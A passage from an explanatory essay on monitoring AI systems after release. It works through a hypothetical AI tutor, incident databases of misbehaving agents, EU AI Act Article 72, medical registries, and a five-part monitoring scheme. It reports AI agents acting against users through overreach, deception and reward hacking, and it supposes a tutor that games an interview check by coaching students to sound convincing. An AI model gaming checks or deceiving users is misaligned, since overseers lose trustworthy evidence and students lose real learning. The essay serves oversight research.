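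The scheme would be less useful for the tutor, because a student who leaves happy with a wrong idea of algebra shows no drop in mood, and a demanding session that teaches a lot may look like a failure. The scheme can also miss harm to people outside the conversation. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message asking somebody for a gift card, a possible scam. The judges noticed only because the user's own messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

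Neither this scheme nor Anthropic's study of Claude.ai followed users after they left the chat. A company that published its students' exam results would go further than either.

### Collecting complaints

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a searchable website from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from GitHub and the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model labelled the entries, which the compilers describe as "Reports, not verified events". About 41 percent involved no real damage and 3.4 percent were severe. Only 217 are labelled "reward hacking", but the compilers' essay of the same title applies the term to the whole collection, using a broader definition that includes overeager agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is far more selective, listing 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against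 its user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception.

Collections like these can alert developers to a kind of fault they hadn't considered, but they can't show how common it is. Suppose an obvious fault in an AI tutor affects 100 sessions and one student in ten posts about it, producing ten reports. A hidden fault that affects 10,000 sessions, but that only one student in 10,000 notices and posts about, would produce one report. Programmers are also probably more likely than schoolchildren to post on GitHub. Reports may also increase simply because more people are using the product.

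### The duty in Article 72

Article 72 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that put them on the market. According to the European Commission's online text, *Article 72*, a provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and use them to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements address risks such as bias and poor accuracy.

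The article does not require exam results or a holdout. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* summarises the Spanish regulator's advice on monitoring plans, which suggests automated alerts and tests of response time and accuracy. A tutor could do well on these tests and trigger no alerts while its students learned very little. A conscientious company could go further, since the article allows it to use data from the schools that deploy the tutor.

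The duty's start date is also unclear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including some in education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. But ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, and the general start date is 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the duty as already in force for some AI in regulated products. However, the postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements providers are supposed to check their systems against, so the duty probably has little practical effect before the later dates.

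The tutor may be exempt even then, because not every AI system used in education counts as high-risk (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). A tutor already lawfully on the market before December 2027 would also be exempt until its design changed significantly. The 2026 regulation dropped plans for a binding monitoring-plan template, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a voluntary one.

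### Following people for years

Medicine has more experience of monitoring products in use. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration monitors drugs' effects across the population and links them to individual doctors' observations. The agency can then add a warning label or, in extreme cases, remove a drug from the market, even if the manufacturer objects. A drug is easier to monitor than an AI tutor because its formula usually stays the same, so evidence from different years can be combined.

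*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) proposes registries and repeated reviews for medical AI. Hospitals would run the monitoring, regulators would set expectations and developers would supply the systems. A similar registry for the tutor could follow students into later courses, as the Air Force Academy's data did.

Stein and colleagues want governments to combine information on which products use an AI model, how people use them, and what incidents and social effects follow. They suggest, for example, comparing economic outcomes with AI use in each region. A government could similarly compare exam results with use of the AI tutor, and might find harm that appears only when former students start work, long after the company has stopped monitoring. But the districts that adopt a tutor first may be richer or have better teachers, so this comparison would provide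 much weaker evidence than a randomised holdout. It also couldn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

Later proposals are more specific about how to compare results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessments that compare real outcomes with risk analyses written beforehand. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose treating an audit as a continuing statistical test of whether a system has broken a stated constraint. For example, the tutor company might require the new tutor's pass rate to stay within one point of the holdout's. These methods are not yet routine. In March, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, drew on three workshops and a literature review to report repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

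### When a check becomes a target

Suppose outside teachers interview some of the tutor's students and find that they can't explain the methods they use. The company could add interview scores to the tutor's reward. A tutor trained on that reward might teach the methods properly, or it might coach students to sound convincing, and the interview scores alone wouldn't show which.

The interviews stay more useful if the company uses them only to decide whether to release a tutor. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with a man looking for a French speaker. If he asks passers-by to translate a phrase, the first to succeed will probably speak French. If he puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to anyone who can say a certain phrase in French, people will look it up before they reach him.

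Let g be the share of candidate tutors that teach well, a the chance that a good one passes the interviews, and b the chance that a bad one does. Among those that pass, the share that teach well is

ga / (ga + (1 − g)b).

If half of the candidate tutors are good, and good ones pass 90 percent of the time and bad ones 30 percent, then 75 percent of the tutors that pass are good. If the company instead trains every candidate until it passes, passing no longer distinguishes good tutors from bad, and in the worst case the share of good tutors stays at 50 percent. According to the essay, even selection achieves little when good candidates are rare. If 1 percent are good and they are only twice as likely to pass, about 2 percent of those that pass are good.

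Using the measure to decide which system to release still makes it somewhat less reliable. Suppose a company tests ten equally good AI tutors on 1,000 students each, and every tutor has a true pass rate of 80 percent. The best result will be about 82 percent on average, by chance. The company can correct this by testing the winner on new students. After several rejections, staff may also learn what the interviewers like, which is harder to prevent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a measure can become a target even if developers use it only to decide when to stop training.

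Keeping a measure out of training can make the system worse, because the best measure of learning is probably also the best one to train on. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the French-speaker essay, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve. The tutor company could train on surprise tests and reserve the interviews for monitoring, so that it doesn't have to train on star ratings.

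Training a model against a check doesn't always make the check useless. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes how researchers trained language models against detectors of their internal states, then built simple new detectors. These recognised harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, close to the results for the original models. This is encouraging, but the researchers had labelled examples for building the new detectors, and they studied the models' internals rather than outcomes in the world.

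In the tutor's case, a new detector would be a new exam, and changing the exam every year would make it harder for the tutor to drill students for it. Results from different years would be hard to compare, but the company could still compare each year's students with the holdout. The company would have to pay for the new exams, and they might all miss the same thing. One online commenter suggested measuring how much different checks have in common by training a model against one misalignment detector and seeing how much worse the others become at finding the misbehaviour that remains.

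The company could also give the interviews to an independent body, such as an exam board, that tells it only whether the tutor passed. The company then couldn't train on the scores, but it also couldn't use them to work out what went wrong, so fixing a fault would take longer. Stein and colleagues add that independent monitors need funding and access to data, and that monitoring paid for by industry can be poor without the right incentives.

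### A scheme for the tutor

The tutor company could combine these ideas with the methods from earlier sections.

1. **Prediction.** Before launch, the company records how much it expects the new tutor to raise the pass rate, given the rise in star ratings. Suppose it predicts 2 points.
2. **Holdout.** It assigns a random share of new students to the old tutor.
3. **Reserved measure.** Outside teachers interview 300 students from each group, and the training team never sees the scores.
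4. **Alarm rule.** If 79 percent pass with the new tutor and 80 percent in the holdout, the shortfall against the prediction is 3 points. If the shortfall passes a threshold set in advance, somebody outside the tutor team must decide within two weeks whether to move students back to the old tutor.
5. **Diagnostic test.** The company has a second tutor ready, trained equally hard on surprise tests instead of stars. After an alarm, it randomly assigns students to both.

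A larger holdout can reveal a shortfall much sooner. Suppose 1,000 students start each week and the company runs a single test at the usual 5 percent significance level. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point shortfall, it needs exam results from about 35 weeks of new students if 10 percent are in the holdout, or about 12 weeks if half are. The results take another 26 weeks to arrive, by which time about 55,000 students will have started with the new tutor under the smaller holdout and 19,000 under the larger one. But if the new tutor is better, a larger holdout keeps more students from using it. The interviews are much less sensitive. With 300 students in each group, they would reliably detect only a gap of about nine points or more in the share who pass.

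Researchers and companies have already tried versions of each part.

| Part | Where somebody has tried it | What is different for the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Athey and colleagues compared predicted effects of job training with nine years of results | The results already existed, so nobody had to commit in advance |
| Holdout | Facebook and Google ran long experiments | They measured activity and clicks |
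| Reserved measure | OpenAI doesn't use its sentiment signal as a training target | The signal covers one conversation |
| Alarm rule | Factories use control charts | Tests on AI systems have mostly used simulations or old data |
| Diagnostic test | Obermeyer and colleagues retrained hospital software on a different objective | They could test it on old records |

None of these examples combines all five parts. The tutor company would also have to keep training on stars for more than a year to get a clear answer about them, even if it released many versions of the tutor in that time.

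### Privacy

With random assignment, the company needs less personal data. A school that knows which tutor each student used can count the passes, failures and absences in each group and send the company only the totals.

Studying individual sessions is more intrusive. OpenAI's judges read only conversations from users whose settings allow it. BITE, the browser extension built by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, kept browsing history on the user's computer unless the user agreed to share data from a particular period. These limits protect users, but those who agree to share may differ from those who refuse, which would distort the results just as students dropping out does.

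Checking small groups is harder. To find out whether the tutor is failing students with dyslexia, somebody has to know which students have it, and that information probably counts as health data. The EU's 2026 regulation lets companies process such sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, if anonymised or synthetic data wouldn't be adequate and the company deletes the data afterwards. The company must also keep other parties from accessing the data, which may make it hard for an independent body to check the results.

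### The incentive not to look

A company that finds a shortfall may have to withdraw a popular tutor, and angry parents or competitors could use the finding against it. A company that never links its tutoring sessions to exam results avoids this risk and saves money. Stein and colleagues observe that AI companies have little incentive to share what they learn from monitoring, and that governments that rely on voluntary reporting may hear mostly from the most cooperative companies. Promising confidentiality might encourage others to report, but conflicts between commercial interests and public safety have sometimes followed where governments offered full confidentiality.

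OpenAI's scheme and Article 72 both leave the developer to collect the evidence and decide what to do about it. Before any student starts, the tutor company could limit its own discretion by giving an exam board its prediction, its rule for raising an alarm and a date for publishing the results. Schools could also send their totals straight to the board. The company could still dispute the results, but it couldn't quietly drop the study after seeing them.
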